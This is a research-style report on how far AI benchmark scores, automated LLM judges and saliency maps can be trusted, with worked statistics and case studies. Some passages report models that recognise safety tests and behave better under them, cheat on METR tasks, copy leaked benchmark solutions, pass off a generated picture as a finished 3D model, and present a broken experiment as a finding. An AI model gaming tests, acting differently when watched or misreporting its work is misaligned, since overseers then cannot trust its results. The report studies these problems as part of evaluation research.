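Anyone with a list of the broken tasks and the model's results could replace this range with a single number. Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its conclusion without the labels for each task. Ganhotra proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail", under which a published score would come with the results of any manual review, the tests' unstated requirements, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the cleaner tasks.

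### Would the project accept the fix?

Even with sound tests, a pass may mean less than it seems to. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the automated grades with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

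The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than under the automated grader, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project.

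Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and a defender of the benchmark could fairly reply that it was never presented as a measure of style. Others broke other code or failed to fix the problem, which the tests should have caught. METR gave the models only one attempt, whereas programmers revise their work after comments, and it does not claim that the models could not have done better. The result counts against reading the score as the share of problems solved, but much less against using it as one piece of evidence among several.

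### Run settings and scoring rules

The scaffold has one of the largest effects of any setting on coding benchmark scores. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Scores on the benchmark also rose significantly in February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environment and limits on text length.

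The company that hosts a model can affect its score even more. Epoch AI tested the open model GLM-4.6 through several hosting companies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model scored around 80% through some hosts and below 40% through others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts cut answers short or rejected requests, and Epoch AI counted the missing answers as wrong for this experiment. It normally fixes such errors before publishing a score, so the gap shows what a careless run could produce.

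Other settings have little effect on the score. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its computers. Leaving them out of another group's results for GPT-5 Mini would have changed the score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Deleting each project's later history matters far more, because that history contains the human fix. The Decoder describes a small model, IQuest-Coder, that beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench because someone had apparently left the history in place and the model copied solutions from it.

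How an evaluator scores attempts to cheat can greatly change a result. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reports three versions for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026: about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

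Developers also change their methods from one release to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* finds that readers can compare only two of the figures in a table of SWE-bench Verified results that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6. Scores on simpler benchmarks are easier to compare. When Epoch AI reran GPQA-Diamond, most developers' published scores were close to its own. Multiple-choice tests like this one have far fewer settings to vary than coding tests with tools.

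### Sampling error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those that its makers could have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a score p on n questions, the usual estimate of this uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, from 71% to 83%. When Epoch AI varied the wording of the prompt and the randomness of the answers, one model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and Epoch AI rightly did not treat the difference as significant.

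Evaluators often run GPQA-Diamond between 8 and 32 times and average the results. That reduces the variation in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty from having only 198 questions. The error formula also treats questions as independent. SWE-bench tasks come from a few projects, and tasks from the same project resemble each other, so the real error is probably larger than the formula gives.

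To compare two models, a reader needs their results on each task as well as their overall scores. Suppose that models A and B attempt the same 500 tasks, and A passes 80% while B passes 77%, a difference of 15 tasks. If each model had attempted a different set of 500 tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 percentage points, and A's 3-point lead could easily be luck. Because they attempted the same tasks, the margin depends on how many tasks only one of them passed. If A passed 30 tasks that B failed, and B passed 15 that A failed, the margin is about 2.6 points and the lead is probably real. If those numbers are 60 and 45, the margin is about 4 points and the lead could again be luck.

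The uncertainty grows when a model passes nearly every task. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little evidence to set an upper limit.

The 80.3% score on SWE-bench Pro has a standard error of 1.5 points and a 95% margin of about 3, but the broken tasks leave a range of 28 points. A correct error bar around the score would therefore leave out most of the uncertainty.

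### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test of safe behaviour may behave better in it than in ordinary use, a problem that mostly doesn't affect coding tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic investigated this in 2025. The model's output openly expressed suspicion of a test about 13% of the time. When researchers suppressed the internal features associated with that suspicion, the model expressed it less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. Even then it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement.

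OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in the system card, a safety report it published with the model in November 2026. The two models performed about the same on most alignment tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests grow more misleading as models improve. The card does not establish that, but its findings do mean that equal scores cannot be assumed to reflect equal behaviour. A model that recognises more of the tests could match its predecessor's score and behave worse outside them.

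### Do rankings survive?

Many people use benchmarks only to find out which model is better, so an error that affects every model equally does them little harm. Moritz Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems treats rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) illustrates the point with two identical benchmarks that have different amounts of random labelling added. Accuracy will differ between them, although they measure the same thing.

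The best evidence comes from image classification. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new 10,000-image test set for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of the 2010s. They took photographs from the same website and period as the original and gave the same kind of paid workers the same instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, far more than the sampling error of about 1 point. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%.

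The order hardly changed. AlexNet stayed in 64th place, and the leader slipped to third, behind models with almost the same accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy almost exactly matched the old figures. On ImageNot, the ranking stayed the same even though accuracy fell much further. The best of the six network designs reached only about 50%, compared with 85% on ImageNet, partly because no person had checked ImageNot's labels.

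Developers train language models on much of the internet, and some models get more training relevant to a given test than others. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagreed about the order of roughly one pair in four. Benchmarks of the same subject agreed little better, with 0.55 for mathematics.

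The researchers then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. Average agreement rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks disagreed on the order of about one pair of models in eight. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. This is strong evidence that unequal preparation had distorted the rankings. However, the extra training requires a set of practice questions and permission to train the model, and the study covered only models of up to 14 billion parameters. The new ranking also shows which model would be best after further training, which is of little use to someone who will use the model as it is.

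The flaws in SWE-bench can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A passes 435 of the 512 sound tasks in SWE-bench Pro and model B passes 384. On the 219 broken tasks, A passes 30, but B has seen many of the solutions and passes 100. B then scores higher, with 484 passes to A's 465, or 66% to 64%, although A is clearly better at programming. Random labelling errors would have lowered both scores and probably left A ahead.

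### What a trained reader checks first

The order of checks depends on whether the reader needs a rate or a ranking, but the tasks come first in either case. An experienced reader opens a few tasks and their tests, then reads failed attempts to find tests that are too strict, and passing attempts to find tests that are too lenient and answers that the model copied.

Software can choose which benchmark questions to check first for flaws. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a method that flags questions that unusually many models get wrong and has a language model explain what might be wrong with each. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had flaws. This figure doesn't measure how many flawed questions the method missed.

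After examining the tasks, a reader checks when they were published, because a model may have trained on anything published before its training ended. A reader comparing two models then checks that both ran with the same scaffold, tasks and number of attempts. Sampling error is the easiest to calculate, but the reader leaves it until last because there is no point in calculating it for a comparison that has already failed an earlier check.

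Epoch AI now does some of this work by reviewing benchmarks and labeling them. It lists SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed". Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in its October reviews, Epoch AI labeled one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed". The reviewers could not find enough information to reach a verdict on another four.

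## Can automated grading replace expert grading?

Hidden tests can grade a code change without anyone reading it, but much of what people ask AI models to do has no such test. There are many good ways to explain an X-ray to a patient, plan an experiment or draw a floor plan, so someone has to judge the result. Developers increasingly use automated judges for this instead of experts.

### How an automated judge works

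Suppose the hospital is considering a chatbot that explains X-ray results to patients, and wants to grade 500 of its explanations. Someone first writes a prompt for the judge. In the simplest design that Dev and colleagues tested at RAND, the prompt contains an instruction to grade, a rubric describing what earns each score, the question, the answer and the reply format. The hospital's rubric might give a 5 to an explanation that states the finding correctly, tells the patient what happens next and defines its medical terms, and a 1 to an explanation that gets the finding wrong. Software sends the prompt 500 times, changing only the question and the answer, and averages the scores.

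The judge model generates a score the same way it generates any other text, so the wording of the prompt can change the score. Temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, can also change it. Dev and colleagues set the temperature to zero to make the scores as repeatable as possible.

The hospital could instead give the judge explanations from two chatbots and ask which is better. Comparing answers avoids having to define what separates a 3 from a 4. However, it doesn't show whether either chatbot is good enough for patients, because one explanation can be better than the other even when both are bad.

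To validate a judge, experts grade a sample of the answers the judge graded. For verdicts such as "the first answer is better", evaluators count how often the judge and the experts agree, or calculate Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For scores on a scale, they measure how far the judge's scores typically are from the experts'. Without experts, evaluators can also run the judge again on the same answers to check whether its verdicts are repeatable, and swap the order of two answers to check whether the verdict depends on which came first.

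### A test of 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran these checks on 21 language models from nine providers, including some of the strongest public models of spring 2026. Over five weeks, they gathered about 541,000 judgments using three sets of paired answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, with experts' verdicts on which answer was better or whether the two tied. JudgeBench has 350 items in subjects such as mathematics and coding, labelled for correctness rather than taste. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each made up of a preferred and a rejected answer.

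On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Multiplied by 100, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than percent agreement for every judge. The average gap was 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap between raw agreement and kappa, can't fully explain a gap as large as the one on MT-Bench. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51. If the three verdicts (first, second or tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be about one third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. A kappa of 0.51 would correspond to raw agreement of only 67%. The discrepancy is probably because the raw figure leaves out every comparison that the experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include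 them. If so, roughly half of the gap comes from chance and half from pairs that the experts considered equally good. Those pairs matter to a developer who wants to know whether a new model is noticeably better than the old one, because a judge that seldom recognises a tie will find differences where experts see none.

| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
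|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.083 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.192 |

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but only the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench. Claude Haiku 4.5 was ten places below Llama on MT-Bench, but its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.65, more than twice Llama's. The MT-Bench ranking means little, because the kappas of neighbouring judges differ by less than 0.01 on average. MT-Bench also tests how well a judge predicts which answer people will like, while JudgeBench tests whether it can find the correct one, such as the answer with a correct proof. A developer who needed a judge for mathematics would therefore have chosen badly by relying on MT-Bench.

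### Judges that contradict themselves

Position bias is a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Norman and colleagues measured it by presenting each pair in both orders. A judge that responds only to the content will pick the first answer half the time, because each answer comes first once. Their measure is the difference between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first answer won. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.192, so the first answer won either 69% or 31% of the time.

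When the researchers reran the same comparisons, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, with a reliability coefficient of 0.992. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also highly repeatable (0.988) but had a strong position bias (0.125). A judge can be both repeatable and biased, although the paper calls this a paradox. One that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, but its choices would give the evaluator no information about the answers. An evaluator who reports only repeatability could therefore recommend one of the worst judges.

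Most of the judges had less position bias. For 13 of the 21 it was 0.05 or lower, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family as Flash, it was 0.002. Reasoning models and the newest models generally did better than small, cheap ones. But a low average can hide inconsistent verdicts, because a bias towards the first answer on some pairs can cancel out a bias towards the second on others. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted how many verdicts changed when they swapped the answers. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o mini changed its verdict on 13% of the pairs in MT-Bench and 38% of those in JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed a smaller share of their verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

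Randomness is a separate cause of contradictions. Norman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of zero, but as little as 70% at a temperature of one. An evaluator can remove most of that variation by lowering the temperature to zero. Position bias takes more work to address. Evaluators usually run every comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments, and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

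The judges had only a small bias toward long answers, though evaluators had also feared they would prefer these whatever their quality. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011, where 1 would mean that length fully determined the verdict. Norman and colleagues contrast this with research from 2023 that attributed 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts to style and length. They used only one prompt, though, and caution that another rubric could bring the bias back. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in seven models to keep the comparison fair, so those models may judge differently in normal use.

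### How close do judges come to expert scores?

The RAND study is the best evidence for automation, because it covers specialised work and compares the automated judges' scores with those of experts. Dev and colleagues used four sets of answers. The first has 235 essays by schoolchildren. The second has 48 answers about laboratory biology, which an older language model wrote and three biologists with doctorates graded. The third, HarmBench, has 596 responses to harmful requests, and three people marked whether each response complied. In the fourth, AI agents tried to order DNA through a supplier's software, and biologists scored how far they got.

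The study measures error as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 6, if the experts give an essay a 4 and the judge gives it a 5, the error is one fifth of the range, or 20%. The table shows the average error of the best judge that used a single rubric.

| Task | Scale | Best judge's error | Non-experts' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 1 to 6 | 11.9% | 15.9% |
| Biology answers | up to 22 points, depending on the question | 12.0% | 18.7% |
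| Harmful requests | 0 to 3 | 9.8% | – |
| Ordering DNA | 0 to 6 | 3.8% | – |

An error of 11.9% on the essays is about 0.6 of a grade. The non-experts, three administrative assistants for the essays and three research assistants for the biology, used the same rubrics. After allowing for differences among individual graders, Dev and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs on the essays. On the biology it was 1.5 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

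By the study's rough estimate, the non-experts would also have cost more than 400 times as much as the judge, even at the pay rates of an online marketplace. A developer choosing between the two has little reason to hire non-experts.

The case for replacing experts is weaker. Their scores served as the correct answers, so the study doesn't show whether a judge comes as close to a panel's average as another expert would. The best judge is as good as a biologist if individual biologists typically differ from the average by 12% of the scale, but much worse if they differ by 4%.

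### Rating scales and rubrics

An average error is also hard to interpret without knowing how spread out the scores are. Suppose experts grade ten essays and give one 2, four 3s, four 4s and one 5. A judge that gave every essay a 3 would be off by 0.7 of a grade on average, or 14% of the scale, without distinguishing good essays from bad ones. That is not far from the 11.9% in the RAND study, although the real essays may have varied more than these ten.

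Two of the RAND tasks happen to provide a check on this problem. When Dev and colleagues used software to optimise the judge's prompt for the DNA task, four different models had exactly the same error, 18.8%, probably because they gave nearly every attempt the same score. With the plain rubric, the same models had errors of 4% to 6%, so those low errors reflect a real ability to tell good attempts from bad ones. On HarmBench, four models had errors of almost exactly 44% after a language model rewrote the rubric, compared with 10% to 15% with the original.

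The HarmBench result also shows that a grader's accuracy can depend on its prompt. GPT-4.1 graded the same responses with an error of 10% under one prompt and 44% under another, so a validation result applies to a model together with its prompt. Dev and colleagues suggest that the extra detail in the longer, rewritten rubric acted as noise.

Splitting a rubric into yes-or-no questions can help a weaker judge. The biology rubrics list points that a good answer should contain, and the researchers had the judge check one point at a time and add up the results. The error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, fell from 26% to 16%. GPT-4.1 did not improve, perhaps because larger models can apply many criteria at once. Yes-or-no questions suit facts that are either present or absent. Persuasiveness is harder to break into such questions, and on the essays the judges usually did worse when the researchers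 split the rubric into smaller criteria.

### The Remote Labor Index

All of these judges read text, but much professional work is delivered as other kinds of files. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. It has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good.

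In mid-2026 the benchmark's makers tried to automate the grading, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes. Their judge was an advanced AI agent that opened both sets of files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. They adjusted its threshold until it accepted about 3% of the projects done by four earlier models, close to the human graders' rate of 3.3%. Then they ran it on two newer models.

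Human evaluators accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects, and the automated judge accepted 17.9%, nearly three times as many. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 8.3% and 18.8%, or 2.3 times as many. The Center for AI Safety estimates that the judge overstates the acceptance rate by about two and a half times across the range of reasonable thresholds.

If each rate covers all 240 projects, the judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's projects and the evaluators accepted 15. The judge therefore wrongly accepted at least 28 of the 225 projects that the evaluators rejected, or 12%. It accepted so few of the earlier models' projects that it can't have wrongly accepted more than about 3.4% of those the evaluators rejected, so its rate of wrong acceptances at least tripled with GPT-5.5.

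This is a serious problem for the measurement view, which relies on estimating a judge's errors and subtracting them. Applying the correction from Lee, Zeng and colleagues with the error rates from the earlier models would still give GPT-5.5 an automation rate of at least 15%, more than double the human figure. The formula is sound, but human graders have to estimate the error rates again for each new model.

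The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans did, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. It correctly placed both newer models well above the earlier ones. Its ordering of the two newer models is weaker evidence, because it separated them by only two projects.

### Why the judge had to open the files

One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture but had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. A grader who looks only at the picture will probably accept it. To catch the fake, a grader has to open the 3D file in design software, turn the model around and compare it with the picture.

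Even honest work can require this kind of inspection. Claude Fable 5, the best model on the index at 15.8%, designed a ring much better than earlier attempts, but a closer look showed that the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded.

Operating such software is still among the things AI agents do worst, so the Center for AI Safety argues that an AI judge has the same weaknesses as the AI workers it grades. This also helps explain why the judge failed on the newer models in particular. A judge can reject obviously bad work at a glance, but as models improve, more of the faults show up only under careful inspection.

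The way the newer models worked may have added to the error. The Center for AI Safety had a second AI agent criticise each result, and the first agent revised its work until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. That process removes only the faults an AI critic can detect, and an AI judge is likely to miss the rest too. Nobody has separated this effect from the improvement in the models.

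The human evaluators are an imperfect standard, as METR's maintainers were. But being too strict or too lenient overall wouldn't explain why the judge matched them on the earlier models and not on the newer ones. The Center for AI Safety also cites a milder result from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, where the automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another.

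### Epoch AI grades work it knows

Epoch AI tested AI models on tasks from its own work and graded them by the standard it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the results from October. As Mantell and Stewart describe the set-up, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, and had one attempt without help.

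The score is the share of rubric items that the work satisfied, and 100% means that Epoch AI would be content to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65%. Hong and colleagues would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that a model could do 65% of the job. The items a model satisfies may also be the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research questions but had trouble turning them into experiments.

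One of GPT-6 Astra's failures shows what an expert grader contributes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. A reader who doesn't know how such experiments work could find that report convincing, and an automated judge with a rubric item such as "identifies a key finding" might well give it credit.

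*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a second round in November, which Epoch AI again graded by hand. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, yet the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number.

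A single index can hide different strengths, which is probably part of the explanation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of the previous pair. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra also scored a record 170 in mathematics, but it trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167. Epoch AI's daily work contains few mathematics problems.

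The kind of grading probably matters too. Benchmarks mostly use tasks that software can mark, but many of Epoch AI's tasks require the grader to judge whether a chart is clear or an experiment is worth running. In November, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main findings. A benchmark with one correct answer per question can do little to penalise these faults.

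The 17-point gap is still a rough figure. If the difference between two models typically varied by 20 points from task to task, its average over October's 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 6 points. The work was also judged by the standards of one small organisation with a distinctive style. One of Fable 5.1's charts failed partly because it was too cluttered compared with an Epoch designer's version, and another employer might have accepted it.

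Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This may be the November study's most worrying result for automated judging, because a developer who uses a model to grade its own answers against a person's could misjudge which are better, as well as by how much.

### When a judge is enough

An automated judge can replace most expert grading when the criteria are clear, experts have checked its grading on the kind of answers it will grade, and the reader needs only a ranking. For example, a biology rubric that lists the facts an answer must contain is clear, but "good enough for a paying client" isn't, because applying it takes professional judgement as well as access to the files.

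The hospital could reasonably use an automated judge to choose between two versions of its chatbot. Doctors would first grade a sample of explanations from both versions, and the judge would then compare the remaining explanations in pairs, with each pair presented in both orders. If the judge's assessments differed from the doctors' more often for one version than for the other, the ranking would be unreliable too.

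Deciding whether the better version is fit for patients requires knowing how many of its explanations are acceptable. On the Remote Labor Index, the judge's estimate of the equivalent number was off by a factor of two or three. The hospital would therefore need doctors to grade the version it intends to use, and to grade again after any major update.

An automated judge can still reduce experts' work by choosing what they read first. On the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators could have checked only the 43 GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted, instead of all 240, and found at least 28 that no client should accept. They would have missed any good project the judge rejected, so they would also have needed to check a random sample of the other 197.

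## How saliency maps are made, and whether they show what the model used

An automated judge grades a model's answers, but the hospital also wants to know how its X-ray program reaches an answer. For an individual patient, the brochure's only evidence is the red patch over the lower right lung. Several methods can produce such a patch, and they compute different things from the same program and X-ray.

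### The plain gradient

The simplest method measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The X-ray enters the program as a list of brightness values x₁, x₂ and so on, and the program turns them into a score S for pneumonia. The saliency of pixel i is the partial derivative of the score:

saliencyᵢ = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

This is the rate at which the score changes when pixel i gets slightly brighter and all the others stay the same. Backpropagation, a procedure also used in training, works back from the score through the layers and computes this rate for every pixel in a single pass.

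Suppose a tiny program computes a score S = 3x₁ − 2x₂ from two pixels. Its gradient is (3, −2) for every image. The first pixel's value in the gradient is 3 even when the pixel is black (x₁ = 0) and adds nothing to the score, because the gradient measures how the score would change if the pixel changed, not how much the pixel contributed. In a real network, the gradient also varies from image to image because each image activates a different set of units.

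### Integrated gradients

A gradient can miss evidence that has already had its full effect. Let x be the amount of cloudiness in a lung, and suppose the program's score is

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The score rises with the cloudiness, x, until x = 1 and then stays at 1. A patient with x = 2 gets a score of 1, and a slight change in cloudiness would not change that score, so the gradient is 0. A gradient map would therefore leave this lung blank, although cloudiness is the only thing the program uses.

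Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function to motivate a method they call integrated gradients. It compares the input x with a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of evidence, such as a black image. The share of the output F that it assigns to pixel i is

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline into the X-ray. In practice, software makes a series of blends of the two, computes the gradient for each blend, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference in brightness between the X-ray and the baseline.

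For the patient with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1. Integrated gradients therefore attributes the whole score to the cloudiness, while the plain gradient attributes none of it. Both calculations are correct, but the plain gradient shows whether a little more cloudiness would change the score, while integrated gradients shows how much of the difference between this patient's score and the baseline's comes from the cloudiness.

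Exact attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, so users can check an approximation by comparing its total with that difference. In the example, five blends give a total of 0.8 instead of 1, and 25 give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 blends usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value.

Two methods can divide the same score differently among the inputs, even if the shares add up correctly in both. Suppose a program's score is the smaller of two values, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole score to x₁ because it is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing costs or profits, give each input half. This method switches on the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one adds. Sundararajan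 and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. SHAP, one of the most widely used explanation methods, is based on Shapley values.

### Grad-CAM

The brochure's patch came from Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for networks that scan an image with many small filters. By a late layer, each filter has produced a coarse grid of activations, with one number for each region of the image. Write Aₖ(i, j) for the activation of filter k in region (i, j). Grad-CAM first gives each filter a weight, which is the average gradient of the score with respect to that filter's grid. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

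weightₖ = average over all regions of ∂S / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ weightₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose there are two filters and four regions. The first filter responds to cloudy tissue and has a weight of 0.5. The second responds to clear lung and has a weight of −0.5, because clear lung lowers the pneumonia score.

| Region of the image | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
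| Top left | 0 | 2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Top right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |

The map highlights the bottom left, where an X-ray normally shows the patient's lower right lung. The bottom right held equally strong evidence against pneumonia, but the last step removed it. Selvaraju and colleagues worked mainly with photographs of objects, where negative regions probably belong to other objects. They found that keeping those regions made the method worse at locating the target object. A doctor reading an X-ray, though, might well want to see the evidence against the diagnosis.

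Grad-CAM is attractive because its map depends on the class being explained. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, it marks the cat for the class "cat" and the dog for the class "dog". Guided backpropagation, an older variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produces nearly the same picture for both. But Grad-CAM's weights are themselves gradients, so it can miss evidence just as the plain gradient does. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) makes this point with the function f(x) above.

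### From numbers to a picture

All of these methods produce a table of numbers, and someone has to decide how to turn it into colours. That decision can change a reader's impression as much as the choice of method does.

The baseline matters most in integrated gradients. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel with the same brightness as the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, however much the program depends on it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so a black baseline plays down the lungs' dark areas, including the pocket of air around a collapsed lung, while a mid-grey baseline plays down mid-grey tissue. MICCAI's *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial for students of medical imaging that trains a small pneumonia classifier, offers both baselines and uses grey by default. In the cloudiness example, moving the baseline from 0 to 1 would cut the attribution from 1 to 0.

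Many maps show absolute values, which hide whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the edges of the lesions had positive values and their interiors had negative ones. They concluded that the network was focusing on the boundaries. A map of absolute values would have highlighted each lesion as a whole, and an eye specialist would probably have assumed that the network recognised lesions much as a person does.

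Thresholds have a similar effect. To draw a box around an object, Selvaraju and colleagues kept only the regions above 15% of the map's maximum. A lower threshold keeps a larger area, and a higher one can make scattered evidence look like a single precise finding.

Gradient maps usually look speckled, so many people smooth them with SmoothGrad. This adds random noise to the image, computes a map, repeats the process N times and averages the results:

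SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) × Σₙ map(x + noiseₙ)

The MICCAI tutorial averages the saliency maps from 20 noisy copies of an image. The averaged map looks more credible than the speckled individual maps, but averaging doesn't test whether those maps showed what the model used.

Grad-CAM maps look smooth because software enlarges them from a coarse grid. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14. If the X-ray is 224 pixels wide and high, the software stretches 196 numbers over 50,176 pixels, so each number covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Interpolation (filling in the gaps with intermediate values) turns the blocks into soft ovals, which can look as though the program had traced an area of disease. A nodule 10 pixels across is smaller than one block, so the grid can't show its outline.

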